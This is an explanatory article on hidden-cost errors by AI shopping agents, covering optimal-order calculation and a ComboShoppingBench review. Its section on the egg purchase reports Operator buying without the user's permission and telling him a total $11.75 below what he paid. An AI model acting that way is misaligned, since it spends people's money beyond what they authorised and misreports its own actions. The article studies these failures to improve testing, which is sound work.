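# Why AI web agents miss minimum orders and delivery fees, and how to test for it

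## What a web agent does when it shops, and the case of the 31-dollar eggs

A web agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by reading web pages or shop data, searching, clicking and ordering. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT can work this way. If a user asks for the cheapest dozen eggs, the agent searches the shops, compares the results, fills a cart and, if it has a means of payment, can place the order.

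The cheapest product does not always make the cheapest order. The listed price, shown beside a product in search results or on its page, leaves out fees and discounts. The payable total is what the buyer ends up paying, including delivery, other fees, taxes and tips. Some shops also refuse small orders. An agent that goes by the lowest listed price can therefore choose an expensive order, or one that the shop will not accept. A hidden-cost error is a wrong choice or report that occurs because the agent did not find, remember or apply a fee or an order rule. Such errors are easy to overlook because the agent still finishes its run, the shop takes the money and the groceries arrive.

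### How an agent works its way through a shop

Web agents run in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the one behind Operator, the agent that bought the eggs. The loop starts with the user's request and standing instructions from the developer. At each step, the software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's context, the text and images the model can draw on for its next output. The model writes out some reasoning about what to do next, using the current screenshot, earlier ones and its past actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user, such as a password.

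Other agents read the text of a page or call a tool that returns the shop's data directly. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, put the share of agent orders that checked out through a commerce protocol at 20% in the week of 23 November 2026. A commerce protocol is an agreed format in which a shop and an agent exchange cart and payment data. Whether the agent reads page text or calls a tool, the loop is much the same. It reads something, acts, and reads the result.

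So an agent can only take into account what it has read. A screenshot shows only the visible part of a page, so a delivery fee further down or behind a "details" link doesn't enter the context until the agent scrolls or clicks. The context also has a maximum size, and visiting several shops can fill it. Developers commonly drop or condense older steps to make room, so a minimum order from the first shop may be gone by the time the agent looks at the third. OpenAI mentions past screenshots in its description but doesn't specify how many the model keeps. A tester therefore needs the trace, the record of everything the agent saw and did in one run, which can be more complete than the agent's context.

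The wording of the request also affects whether the agent succeeds. OpenAI published trials in which Operator had to find a London concert hall for under £90 an hour. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt specified the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 when the prompt did neither. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the gap is wide enough that passing a price task with one phrasing should not count as passing it in general.

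The agent's loop can end with an answer to the user or with a purchase. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) includes an extract from Operator's standing instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. The instructions required the model to ask for confirmation before submitting a purchase, but told it not to ask before adding items to a cart. Operator could therefore fill a cart and look at the resulting charges before asking the user to confirm the order.

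### What goes into a bill, and when the shop shows it

The disclosure point of a fee or rule is the step at which a shop first shows it. This can be the search results, the product page, the cart or the checkout. The table gives the usual disclosure point for each part of a grocery or delivery bill. Shops differ a good deal, so a tester has to note the actual disclosure points of each shop in the test.

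| Part of the bill, or order rule | What it is | Usual disclosure point |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | The price of the product before fees and discounts | Search results or product page |
| Delivery fee | The charge for bringing the order, which may vary with address, time and order size | Cart or checkout; sometimes search results |
| Service fee | The platform's charge for handling the order, often a percentage of the goods | Checkout |
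| Priority fee | An optional surcharge for faster delivery | Checkout, with the choice of delivery time |
| Bag fee | A small charge for packaging | Checkout |
| Taxes | Sales tax or similar, where the listed price excludes it | Checkout, once the shop has an address |
| Tip | A voluntary payment to the courier, for which the site may suggest an amount | Checkout |
| Discount or voucher | A reduction, often with a condition such as a minimum spend or a first order | Search results or product page; the condition may surface only at checkout |
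| Minimum order | The value of goods below which the shop refuses the order | Search results or cart |
| Free-delivery threshold | The value of goods from which the shop drops its delivery fee | Search results or cart |

Most of these entries add to the bill or reduce it. The minimum order and the free-delivery threshold instead depend on what else is in the cart. A buyer may have to add a filler item, a product bought only to reach the minimum or the threshold, and can sometimes lower the payable total by buying more.

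An agent tends to choose a shop from the search results, but many of the charges that determine whether it chose well appear at checkout. To compare shops properly, it may have to take a cart most of the way through checkout at each one. That often requires an address and an account, and the account may have a credit card attached.

### The egg purchase

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) gave ordering groceries as a typical use and named Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, among the companies it was working with. Operator bought a dozen eggs for the journalist Geoffrey Fowler on 7 February, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems. Fowler told the story in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent'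 manage my life* (2025).

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also gave it the logins it needed for grocery delivery services, without thinking at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato and noticed the site's $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

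Fowler could reconstruct only some of what had happened. Operator had found a dozen large white eggs on Instacart for $13.19 and ordered them. Instacart added $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, bringing the bill to $31.43. The extras came to $18.24, more than the eggs. Operator did turn down an Instacart membership. It also reported the purchase to Fowler, but gave the total as $19.68.

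### Four failures in one order

Operator saw Mercato's minimum order and changed course, but it didn't work out how much meeting the minimum would cost. At $5.99 a carton, three cartons come to $17.97, which is below the $20 minimum, and four come to $23.96. Four dozen eggs from Mercato would have cost less than one dozen from Instacart if Mercato's delivery and other charges stayed below $7.47. Using a cheap filler item to bring the cart closer to $20 would have left more room for those charges. Fowler's account doesn't give Mercato's delivery fee, so we can't tell from it which shop was cheaper. Operator couldn't tell either, since by that account it left before it had a total. It was allowed to find out, because Fowler had just suggested adding eggs and Operator's published instructions let it fill a cart without asking.

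Operator's choice of substitute was a separate failure. It switched from eggs listed at $5.99 to eggs listed at $13.19, which were more than twice as expensive before any fees, so a low listed price doesn't explain the mistake. Fowler could find no clear reason for the purchase. The $3 priority fee is especially hard to reconcile with his request, which was for cheap eggs and didn't mention fast delivery. Without that fee, the order would still have cost $28.43.

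The reported total, meaning the total that the agent gives the user, was $19.68, which was $11.75 below the payable total. Fowler thought it likely that Instacart's checkout screen had obscured some of the fees. That may well be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because no selection of the items on the bill adds up to $19.68. Perhaps the screen showed an earlier estimate, or perhaps the model misread a figure. Operator did misread one in another of Fowler's tests. He asked it to find a cheaper internet plan from Comcast, his provider, and it came back with one at $13 a month, but the page gave "-$13", the difference from what he was already paying.

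Finally, Operator bought the eggs without permission. Fowler had asked it to find eggs, and OpenAI's launch page said Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. This failure is separate from the arithmetic, because it would have been just as much a failure if Operator had bought the cheapest eggs in the city.

A tester has good reason to keep the four apart, because an agent can pass a check for one and still commit the others. Operator would pass a test that checks only whether the agent noticed the minimum order. If the test checks only for consent, an agent that requests approval for a $19.68 order also passes, even though the user then approves a figure that is wrong by more than a third.

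Operator may not have computed the Mercato total because the request never explicitly asked for one. The Comcast test gives this explanation some support. When Fowler asked for the full price of the plan with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right figure and also found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. So it could work out a full price, at least on one page of one site. But Fowler's remark about adding eggs to check the final price was a fairly plain hint, and Operator still went elsewhere. Each test was a single run, and Fowler published no trace of either, so the tests don't show whether the agent lost sight of the hint, gave it too little weight or ruled the shop out because of the minimum order.

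### OpenAI's reply, and what became of Operator

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the product's safety document, had already listed mistakes that are hard to reverse among the risks and confirmation prompts among the defences.

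The reply, as quoted in The Washington Post, addresses the missing permission but does not explain the wrong total or the switch from Mercato. Asking the user more often might help with the switch, if the agent asks before it gives up on a shop, but it would do little about the wrong total.

Operator did not last long as a separate product. A later version ran on OpenAI's o3 model, and OpenAI again said it aimed to have the agent ask before submitting a purchase. In July 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company moved Operator's core functions into ChatGPT and announced that the standalone site would close. OpenAI later scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working in August 2026 and moved the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) began to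 let outside developers build agents that work in a browser it hosts, though the developer's own application must handle sign-in and the approval of websites. The egg purchase therefore shows how an order could go wrong on an early system, built on GPT-4o and no longer available, but not how often today's agents go wrong in the same way.

The 2026 holiday season was the first in which consumers had widely available assistants that could both find deals and complete the purchase, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Most people still make the payment themselves, however. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* cites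 a Salesforce figure of about 8% for shoppers who have let an agent buy something. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that agents placed only about $20 million of orders through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, though Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders on its own network as in the previous year's peak season.

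## Working out which order is really the cheapest

To measure how much an agent overpaid, a tester needs to know what the cheapest order would have cost. That cost can't be determined for the egg purchase, but in a planned test the tester knows every price and rule and can calculate it. This is harder than adding up a receipt because the calculation has to include orders the agent never placed.

### The rule for one shop

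Let S be the goods subtotal, which is the sum of the listed prices of everything in the cart. Let B be the shop's delivery fee, T its free-delivery threshold and M its minimum order. Before discounts and other charges:

- If S is below M, the shop refuses the order, and there is no payable total.
- If S is at least M but below T, the buyer pays S + B.
- If S is at least M and at least T, the buyer pays S.

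Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, use this rule to check takeout orders in a simulated marketplace. A shop without a minimum order has an M of zero, and a shop that always charges for delivery has no T. When an order is spread over several shops, the rule applies to each cart separately, so two carts of 15.00 don't meet a minimum of 20.00 at either shop. The tester then adds up the carts and puts in the rest of the bill:

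payable total = goods − discounts + delivery + other fees, taxes and tips

*Joint Pricing and Contingent Free-Shipping Decisions in B2C Transactions* lists the three most common delivery policies as free delivery on every order, free delivery above a cutoff, and a fee that rises with the size of the order. The rule covers the first two, with B set to zero for free delivery on every order. For a rising fee, the tester has to replace B with the shop's fee table. If the fee depends on the address or the hour, the test needs a fixed address and delivery slot.

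### Three shops and a carton of eggs

Here is an invented example with three shops. The user wants a certain number of cartons of eggs, and for now an agent can reach a minimum or a threshold only by adding more cartons.

| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed price of one carton | 6.00 | 8.00 | 11.00 |
| Minimum order | 20.00 | none | none |
| Delivery fee | 3.00 | 6.00, free from 25.00 | 1.00 |
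| Total if the user wants one carton | 27.00 (buying four) | 14.00 | 12.00 |
| Total for two cartons | 27.00 (buying four) | 22.00 | 23.00 |
| Total for three cartons | 27.00 (buying four) | 30.00 | 34.00 |
| Total for four cartons | 27.00 | 32.00 | 45.00 |

For one carton, ranking by payable total reverses the ranking by listed price. An agent that goes by listed price picks A and has to buy four cartons for 27.00, when C would have delivered one for 12.00. Its excess payment, the payable total of its order minus that of the cheapest order that meets the request, is 15.00. An agent that picks B has an excess payment of only 2.00, so the measure distinguishes small mistakes from large ones.

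The cheapest shop depends on the quantity. C is cheapest for one carton, B for two, and A for three or four. An agent that chooses C for one carton and returns there for four pays 18.00 more than it would at A.

Now suppose that B also sells a filler item at 1.50. Three cartons from B come to 24.00, which is 1.00 short of free delivery, so the buyer pays 30.00 with the delivery fee. Adding the filler item brings the total to 25.50 with free delivery, which beats A's 27.00. But if A sells an item at 2.00, three cartons plus that item reach A's minimum exactly and cost 23.00 with delivery, making A cheaper again. The tester therefore needs to know the prices of items the user didn't ask for.

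A filler item lowers the bill when it closes the gap to the free-delivery threshold and costs less than the delivery fee. It can only do both if the goods already in the basket are worth more than the threshold minus the fee. At store B, that means more than 19.00 and less than 25.00. Two cartons come to 16.00, so the filler would have to cost at least 9.00 to save a 6.00 fee. A similar shortcut works for minimum orders. Any order at store A costs at least 23.00 (20.00 of goods and 3.00 for delivery), whatever filler is available, so A can't be the cheapest place to buy one carton.

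### Shortcuts that miss the cheapest order

An agent that adds one item at a time, keeping it only if the total falls, can miss the cheapest cart. Suppose B's only filler item costs 0.60. Adding one to the three cartons brings the goods to 24.60, still below the threshold, and raises the total from 30.00 to 30.60. If the agent stops there, it misses that adding a second one would bring the total down to 25.20.

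Another approach builds the order one product at a time, always choosing the purchase that adds least to the bill, including delivery. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches to Solve the Internet Shopping Optimization Problem* (Lopez-Loces, Musial and colleagues, 2016) describes a method of this kind, called MinMin, and notes that flat delivery fees can lead it to a poor order. Suppose the user of the egg shops wants one carton and a bag of coffee, which B sells at 7.00, C sells at 12.00 and A doesn't stock. The cheapest first step is eggs from C, at 12.00 with delivery. Coffee from C then adds 12.00, while coffee from B would add 13.00 with delivery, so the method chooses C again, for a total of 24.00. Buying both from B would cost only 21.00, but the method misses this order because at each step it counts B's whole delivery fee against a single product.

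Buying each product wherever its listed price is lowest goes wrong for the opposite reason, because the buyer pays too many delivery fees. *Internet Shopping Optimization Problem* (Błażewicz, Kovalyov and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with five books and six shops. Taking each book from its cheapest shop means ordering from four shops and costs 210, with 165 for the books and 45 for delivery. Buying all five from the cheapest single shop costs 203. The cheapest order uses two shops and costs 189, with 169 for the books and 20 for delivery. An agent that compared only complete baskets at single shops would also miss this two-shop order.

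### The internet shopping optimization problem

Błażewicz and colleagues named the general problem the Internet shopping optimization problem. A buyer wants n products and can choose among m shops. Each shop has its own price for each product it stocks and charges one flat delivery fee if the buyer orders anything there. The task is to choose a shop for each product so that the total of prices and delivery fees is as low as possible.

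Finding the cheapest order has been proved to be NP-hard in the strong sense. NP-hard means that a method that solved every case in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the case could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found such a method. "In the strong sense" means that the problem stays hard even when all the prices are small numbers. The proof makes every product free and every delivery fee equal to one, so the bill is the number of shops used. The buyer then has to find the smallest group of shops that together stock the whole list, which is a well-known hard problem. On long lists, fast methods can't even guarantee a bill reasonably close to the lowest one, unless fast methods also exist for these hard problems.

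Discounts can also make the cheapest order hard to find. *The Clever Shopper Problem* (Bulteau, Hermelin and colleagues, 2018) leaves out delivery fees and gives each shop a discount above a spending threshold. Deciding whether the buyer can stay within a given budget is then NP-complete (as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check), even with only two shops. Suppose both shops charge the same prices and each takes 1 off the bill once the buyer has spent half the value of the list there. To get both discounts, the buyer must split the list into two piles of exactly equal value, and no known method does that quickly for every list. This particular proof needs very large prices, so it has little bearing on groceries.

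These results describe how the work can grow as lists and prices get larger, but they should matter little to a tester, because a test case can be small. With five books and six shops, there are 6⁵, or 7,776, ways to assign the books, and a computer can price them all in well under a second.

### Steps of an exact solver

Błażewicz and colleagues give two ways to enumerate the possible orders. The first checks every assignment of products to shops. The second checks every group of shops, at most 64 groups for six shops, and buys each product from the cheapest shop in the group. The second is often faster, but it is guaranteed to find the cheapest order only when delivery fees are flat. With a free-delivery threshold, moving a product to a more expensive shop can lower the total bill, and the second method leaves out such orders.

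Bulteau and colleagues have a method that suits shops with thresholds better. It starts from each shop's price for a whole bundle of products and then combines the shops one by one. Because it never looks inside that price, a tester can build delivery, minimum orders and filler items into it. The steps for a shopping test are then:

1. Record every price, fee and order rule in whole cents, so that rounding can't push a cart over or under a threshold.
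2. For each shop, list every bundle, meaning every selection from the shopping list, including the empty one. Rule out a bundle if the shop doesn't stock all of it. If the user wants four cartons, treat them as four products.
3. To each remaining bundle, add every combination of filler items that the test allows, including none. With five kinds of filler and a limit of three pieces, there are 56 combinations.
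4. Price each resulting cart with the one-shop rule, try every legal combination of vouchers, and keep the lowest total for the bundle. The empty bundle costs nothing. If no cart reaches the minimum order, rule the bundle out.
5. Start with one shop and bring in the others in turn. For each bundle, find the cheapest split between the new shop and the shops already included.
6. When all the shops are in, read off the lowest total for the full list. Trace the splits back to recover the order itself, and keep every order that ties for first place.

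Once the bundles have their prices, combining the shops takes about m × 3ⁿ steps for n products and m shops. For ten products and five shops, that is roughly 295,000 steps, compared with almost 9.8 million possible ways to assign the products to shops. The method assumes that purchases at one shop don't affect the price at another. A voucher that covers goods from several shops breaks that assumption, so the tester has to price complete orders instead.

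For longer lists, the tester can use integer programming, which means writing the problem as linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers and giving it to a standard solver. Lopez-Loces and colleagues use one variable for each pair of product and shop, equal to 1 if the buyer gets that product there, and another for each shop, equal to 1 if the buyer uses the shop at all. Their model minimizes prices plus delivery fees, subject to buying each product exactly once. It covers only flat fees, but minimum orders and free delivery are easy to add. For a minimum order of M, the goods bought at a shop must be worth at least M times the variable for using it. For free delivery on orders of at least T, a further variable cancels the fee when it equals 1, which is allowed only if the goods are worth at least T. Filler items need variables for their quantities.

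The paper's model gave the same results as full enumeration on small cases. It solved a case built from 6,387 real shop offers in 1.05 seconds, though some of the largest artificial cases took several minutes. Thresholds may slow it down, but a test with a handful of shops is far smaller than the real case or the largest artificial ones.

Checking one solver against another is worth copying, because an error in the answer key can cause correct agents to be marked as failing. The agents' results provide another check, since a negative excess payment means that either the agent's order doesn't meet the request or the solver missed a cheaper order.

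### What vouchers do to the total

To price a voucher, the tester has to know which goods it covers, its minimum spend, any cap on its discount, which other vouchers it excludes and when it applies. Li and colleagues set all of this out for their simulated marketplace. Goods outside a voucher's scope neither count towards its minimum spend nor receive its discount. Fixed-amount vouchers are applied before percentage vouchers. The minimum spend is checked against the original price of the goods in scope, while a percentage discount applies to the price left after earlier vouchers. The buyer can use only one voucher from an exclusion group. The full delivery fee is added last.

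In one worked example, the goods cost 150 yuan. The first voucher takes 20 yuan off if the goods total at least 120, which leaves 130. The second takes 10% off, up to 20 yuan. Ten percent of 130 is 13, so 117 remains, and a 5 yuan delivery fee brings the final payment to 122 yuan.

Small changes to the rules change that answer. If the percentage voucher applied first, it would take 15 off the full 150, the fixed voucher would reduce 135 to 115, and the buyer would pay 120. If the two vouchers couldn't be combined, the fixed one would be the better choice, and the buyer would pay 135. If the percentage voucher were capped at 10, the total would be 125. An agent that assumes the wrong order for applying the vouchers can be wrong by several yuan even if its arithmetic is correct.

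The exact wording of a condition also matters. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a voucher for 10% off, up to 10. On goods worth 112, the cap cuts the discount from 11.20 to 10, so the buyer pays 102. In the user's request, the voucher is valid only when the goods exceed 83, but the summary beside it gives 83 as the minimum order value. A cart of exactly 83 meets only the second condition. A tester who uses such a voucher should settle which condition is meant or avoid carts worth exactly the threshold.

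Vouchers can also affect the delivery fee. Li and colleagues compare the free-delivery threshold with the price of the goods before vouchers, but a shop could instead use the price after them. Suppose the buyer applies a 1.00 voucher to the order from B for three cartons and the 1.50 filler item, which costs 25.50. The buyer pays 24.50 if B uses the price before the voucher. If B uses the price after it, the goods fall below the 25.00 threshold, B adds the delivery fee, and the buyer pays 30.50. The order is then 5.00 more expensive than it would be without the voucher, so the solver should always include the option of using none. Checking every combination takes little computation, since six vouchers allow at most 64.

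### What "cheapest" means when the user didn't say

So far we have taken a request like Fowler's to mean the lowest payable total for an order that includes a dozen eggs, which is the natural reading. But the request is vague enough that, for one carton, a determined person could argue for any of the three shops.

Four cartons of eggs from A cost 27.00, or 6.75 each, and one carton from C costs 12.00. A is the better buy if each of the three spare cartons is worth more than 5.00 to the user. That could be reasonable for eggs, which keep for weeks, but it would be absurd for four hot dinners. The simplest convention is to give surplus goods no value, which suits a user who asked for one carton and said nothing about stocking up. Under this convention, though, a shop with a large minimum order looks expensive even when the user would gladly have eaten the surplus.

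The cheapest order can include a filler item that the user doesn't want. Li and colleagues tell agents to add another item from the same shop, or change shops, when a cart is below the minimum order. Their instructions for writing the grading criteria also allow a criterion against obviously unrelated products added only to qualify for a voucher. So a tester has to decide which fillers are acceptable, such as a lemon or a phone cable added to an order of eggs. The tester also needs a rule for returns, because an agent could in principle add a filler item to get free delivery and send it back later for a refund. *Asking Less, Getting More?*, by Hirche, Gijsenberg and Bijmolt, studies filler purchases in connection with the returns that online shops receive. Unless the user has asked to return the filler, the answer key should assume that the buyer keeps everything.

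Suppose B offers a free membership trial that waives the delivery fee. One carton then costs 8.00, the lowest total of all. But if the trial renews at 10.00 a month and the user forgets to cancel, the carton has cost 18.00 by the first renewal. A trial also commits the user to something beyond the order, so the sensible default is to forbid it unless the request allows it. If the user already has a membership, the calculation should include its benefits.

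Tips can also change which order is cheapest. If C's checkout includes a suggested tip of 3.00 and B's includes none, C's total rises to 15.00 and B is cheapest at 14.00. An agent told only to find the cheapest order could set every tip to zero, which would embarrass some users. In the request, the tester can set one tip for all shops, which may be zero. The tip then still counts towards the total but doesn't affect which shop is cheapest. The answer key should leave out optional priority fees unless the request is for fast delivery.

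The tester has to make these choices before running any agent, because someone who has already seen the orders can nearly always find a reading of the request that makes a bad order seem right or a good one seem wrong. Where possible, the request itself should state the choice ("I only need one carton, and don't sign me up for anything"), so that the agent has the same information the tester used to work out the correct answer. If the test is meant to use a vague request, the tester can list the acceptable readings and work out the cheapest order under each.

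Asking people what they mean also helps. Li and colleagues needed to define a budget of "about" a certain amount, so they surveyed 35 people. The median respondent accepted a final payment up to 17% below the stated amount or 13% above it, and the researchers settled on 15% either way, with a margin of at least 5 yuan for small orders. Thirty-five people is a small sample, but it is a better basis than one tester's judgment. A similar survey could establish how many people who ask for the cheapest dozen eggs would be happy to receive four dozen.

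## How often agents get the total wrong in existing benchmarks

Four shopping benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to hidden-cost errors, but their main results don't report how often agents miss a minimum order or a delivery fee. The closest figure comes from ComboShoppingBench, where the agent with the best overall score gave a complete and correct account of the bill in 90.4% of tasks, and the agent with the worst overall score did so in 45.0%.

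How useful such a figure is to a tester depends on whether the test shops have delivery fees and minimum orders, whether the agent has to discover them or receives them along with the prices, and whether the scoring checks the payable total. If a benchmark has no fees, an agent that ignores fees will not score lower for it.

### How ComboShoppingBench works

Li and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com published ComboShoppingBench in August 2026. In each of its 291 tasks, a user asks for several products that belong together, such as a phone with accessories that fit it, or a takeout meal for three to five people. Of these tasks, 151 involve only ordinary online shopping, 90 involve takeout or instant retail (fast delivery from a local store), and 50 combine the two kinds of shopping. The user always states a budget and has five or six coupons.

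The agents search a frozen copy of a catalogue with about 4.3 million products from ordinary online shopping and 341,204 from 5,171 takeout and local stores. For these stores, the catalogue also records delivery fees, free-delivery thresholds and minimum orders.

The researchers built each task backwards from a valid order. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched the catalogue and put together a basket, and a program checked it against the stores' order rules. GPT-5.5 then wrote the coupons. Some are traps, such as a large percentage off with a low cap. The instructions also allowed a coupon whose threshold the basket just misses, so that a buyer would have to add an item to use it. A program worked out the lowest payable total for the basket and set the budget around that amount. Finally, GPT-5.5 wrote the user's request and the criteria for judging the products.

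The hidden basket proves that the task has a solution, but an agent can pass with any basket that meets the request. Of 1,729 successful outputs, only 7.2% matched the hidden basket exactly, and 33.1% had no product in common with it.

The agent has four tools: a search of the ordinary shop, a search across local stores, a search within one store, and a calculator. It never fills a cart or reaches a checkout. It has to recommend products and coupons in writing and set out the bill within 16 steps. GPT-5.5 extracts the selections from this text, and code rebuilds the orders and recomputes the payable total from catalogue prices and store rules.

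An agent passes a task only if its answer passes four checks:

- The products meet every criterion for that request. There are 10.65 criteria on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, judges them.
- The coupons are valid for the order, no other legal combination would save more, and the payable total falls within the budget. Code checks all of this.
- The recommendation is clear and explains its choices. Gemini judges this on five criteria.
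- The bill in the recommendation is complete and correct. Gemini compares the agent's figures, including the delivery fee and the final payment, with the recomputed ones, and allows a difference of up to 0.05 yuan.

The fourth check, which Li and colleagues call claim faithfulness, covers the reported total. An agent can also fail it by leaving out the price of a single item, so its failure rate overstates how often the total itself was wrong.

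### What the agents scored

Li and colleagues tested 11 models with and without thinking (extended written reasoning before the model acts). Across these 22 configurations, the agents passed 27% of the time, and 21 tasks had no passes. The table shows eight configurations, with the percentage of tasks that passed each check.

| Model | Thinking | Products fit | Best coupons | Within budget | Faithful bill | Whole task |
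|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | on | 83.8 | 94.2 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 64.9 | 39.2 | 61.9 | 70.8 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | on | 75.3 | 91.8 | 83.5 | 90.4 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 69.8 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 77.7 | 93.1 | 80.4 | 94.5 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 76.6 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 94.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | on | 60.5 | 27.1 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 5.2 |
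| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 62.5 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 81.1 | 12.4 |

The overall score in the last column is a poor guide to how well an agent handles money. With thinking turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on products, coupons, budgets and bills, but its overall score fell from 49.8% to 11.3% because only 19.6% of its recommendations passed the presentation check. The separate checks are more useful to a tester who cares about the bill.

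GPT-5.5, by contrast, handled money worse with thinking switched off. It found the best coupons in 94.2% of tasks with thinking and 39.2% without, and its rate of faithful bills fell from 90.4% to 70.8%. So if a company tests its agent with thinking and then releases it in a faster mode without thinking, the test results may not apply to the released version.

Even with thinking enabled, GPT-5.5 failed nearly four in ten tasks, although it passed each of the four checks more than 83% of the time. If the check results were independent, those pass rates would give an overall score of about 59%, close to the actual 61.2%. So its mistakes were spread across different tasks, with the products wrong in one and the bill wrong in another.

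Each configuration attempted each task only once. With 291 tasks, chance alone could move a score near 50% or 60% by about six points in either direction, so the four configurations that scored between 49.5% and 52.9% are too close to rank with any confidence.

### Where the agents went wrong

Agents met most of the criteria for a typical request but often missed one or two, and a single miss fails the task. As requests became longer, the failure rate for individual product criteria rose only from about 4.8% to 6.6%, but the share of tasks with every criterion met dropped sharply because each added criterion is another chance to fail. If each criterion had an independent 5% chance of failing, an agent would meet all ten criteria 60% of the time, but all fifteen only 46% of the time.

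The same arithmetic should apply to order rules. A cart with a minimum order, a free-delivery threshold and a voucher condition gives an agent several chances to fail, even if it usually handles each rule correctly. Agents most often failed product requirements that link several items, such as compatibility, followed by quantity requirements. Quantity errors can also affect the bill, because one carton too few can take a cart below the minimum order.

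Most discount errors involved coupons that exclude one another. About 70% of the benchmark's coupons belonged to an exclusion group. Agents rarely overlooked coupons that they could combine. When agents ran without thinking, they chose the wrong coupon from an exclusion group in 15% of cases and used none of its coupons in another 15%. With thinking, those rates fell to 8% and 7%.

Coupon tasks give indirect evidence about delivery fees. To choose between two coupons that can't be combined, an agent has to work out the total bill with each and compare them. It has to do the same when two shops charge different fees, so an agent that can't reliably choose the right coupon probably can't reliably choose the cheaper shop. However, the agent has the coupon rules from the start and may not have the shops' fees.

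Thinking raised the overall score of ten of the eleven models. The exception was Qwen3.6-27B. With thinking on, its average calculator use fell from 4.21 calls per task to 1.19, and it made more calculation errors. Li and colleagues suggest that it relied on its own reasoning where it needed exact computation, which seems plausible. But fewer calls can't fully explain Qwen's result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 7.04 calls to 1.92 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.10 to 1.29, and both chose the best coupons more often. Presumably they could do more of the sums correctly without the tool. A tester should therefore check the sums in the trace and not treat a low number of calculator calls as an error.

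When the user asked to spend "around" a certain amount, only 49% of outputs fell within the accepted range, and 36% fell below it. In one example, "around 300 yuan" means 250 to 350 yuan, so an order for 240 fails. Li and colleagues set the lower limit because a much cheaper basket may be of lower quality or leave something out. But a test of whether an agent finds the cheapest order wouldn't count underspending as a mistake.

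The results for fixed upper limits are more useful for that purpose. Agents stayed within them 85% of the time. Because there was no lower limit, the other 15% should be orders that cost too much and outputs from which the code couldn't work out a total.

### Limits of ComboShoppingBench for hidden costs

When an agent searches across stores in ComboShoppingBench, the results include each store's delivery-fee rules and minimum order, and the agent's instructions explain how to apply them. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether agents apply rules they have been given. That is worth testing, because Operator had seen Mercato's minimum order and still didn't work out what it meant for the price of eggs. But a good score can't show that an agent would find a fee that first appears at checkout.

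The ordinary online shop has no shipping fee, so 151 of the 291 tasks can't produce a delivery-fee error. GPT-5.5 with thinking failed the check on its bill in 28 tasks, but the main results don't divide the score by type of shopping. The failure rate on the 140 tasks with takeout or local stores could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all 28 failures were in the ordinary shop, to 20%, if none were.

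Minimum orders are even harder to isolate. According to the paper's appendix, the main text reports a score for order feasibility, which covers minimum orders, but the main results table has no such column. The general description of the checking program includes feasibility, but the definition of a pass on the second check mentions only coupons and the budget, so it is unclear whether an order below the minimum always fails the task. The code evidently works out which orders a store would refuse, so Li and colleagues could settle this by publishing the feasibility column.

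An agent can also forget a delivery fee and stay within budget. The median target amount for takeout and instant-retail tasks is 31.50 yuan, and the upper limit is at least 5 yuan above the cost of the hidden basket. If that basket costs 30 yuan, the limit is at least 35 yuan. An agent that finds goods for 31 yuan and forgets a 3 yuan delivery fee still passes the budget check, because the order totals 34 yuan. The check on the bill should catch the missing fee.

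A more basic limitation is that the tasks don't require the cheapest order. The agent has to use the best coupons for its basket, but the basket can cost as much as the budget allows. With a limit of 35 yuan, an agent could pay 22 for a meal or 34 for an equally good one and stay within budget. The benchmark doesn't measure overpayment, so it can't reveal when an agent keeps choosing stores with low listed prices and high delivery fees.

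The bill has no service fees, taxes or tips, and the frozen catalogue has no fees that vary with distance or time of day. Leaving these out makes the results easier to reproduce but also makes the bill simpler than the one Fowler received from Instacart.

Gemini's check on the bill itself seems sound on the available evidence. Two people and an expert reviewed 114 of its judgments and agreed with 99% of them. However, all 114 came from 30 outputs by one model, and the reported accuracy figures imply that only six were true failures. Newer models have come out since Li and colleagues ran their tests, so 61.2% may not be the best an agent could score today.

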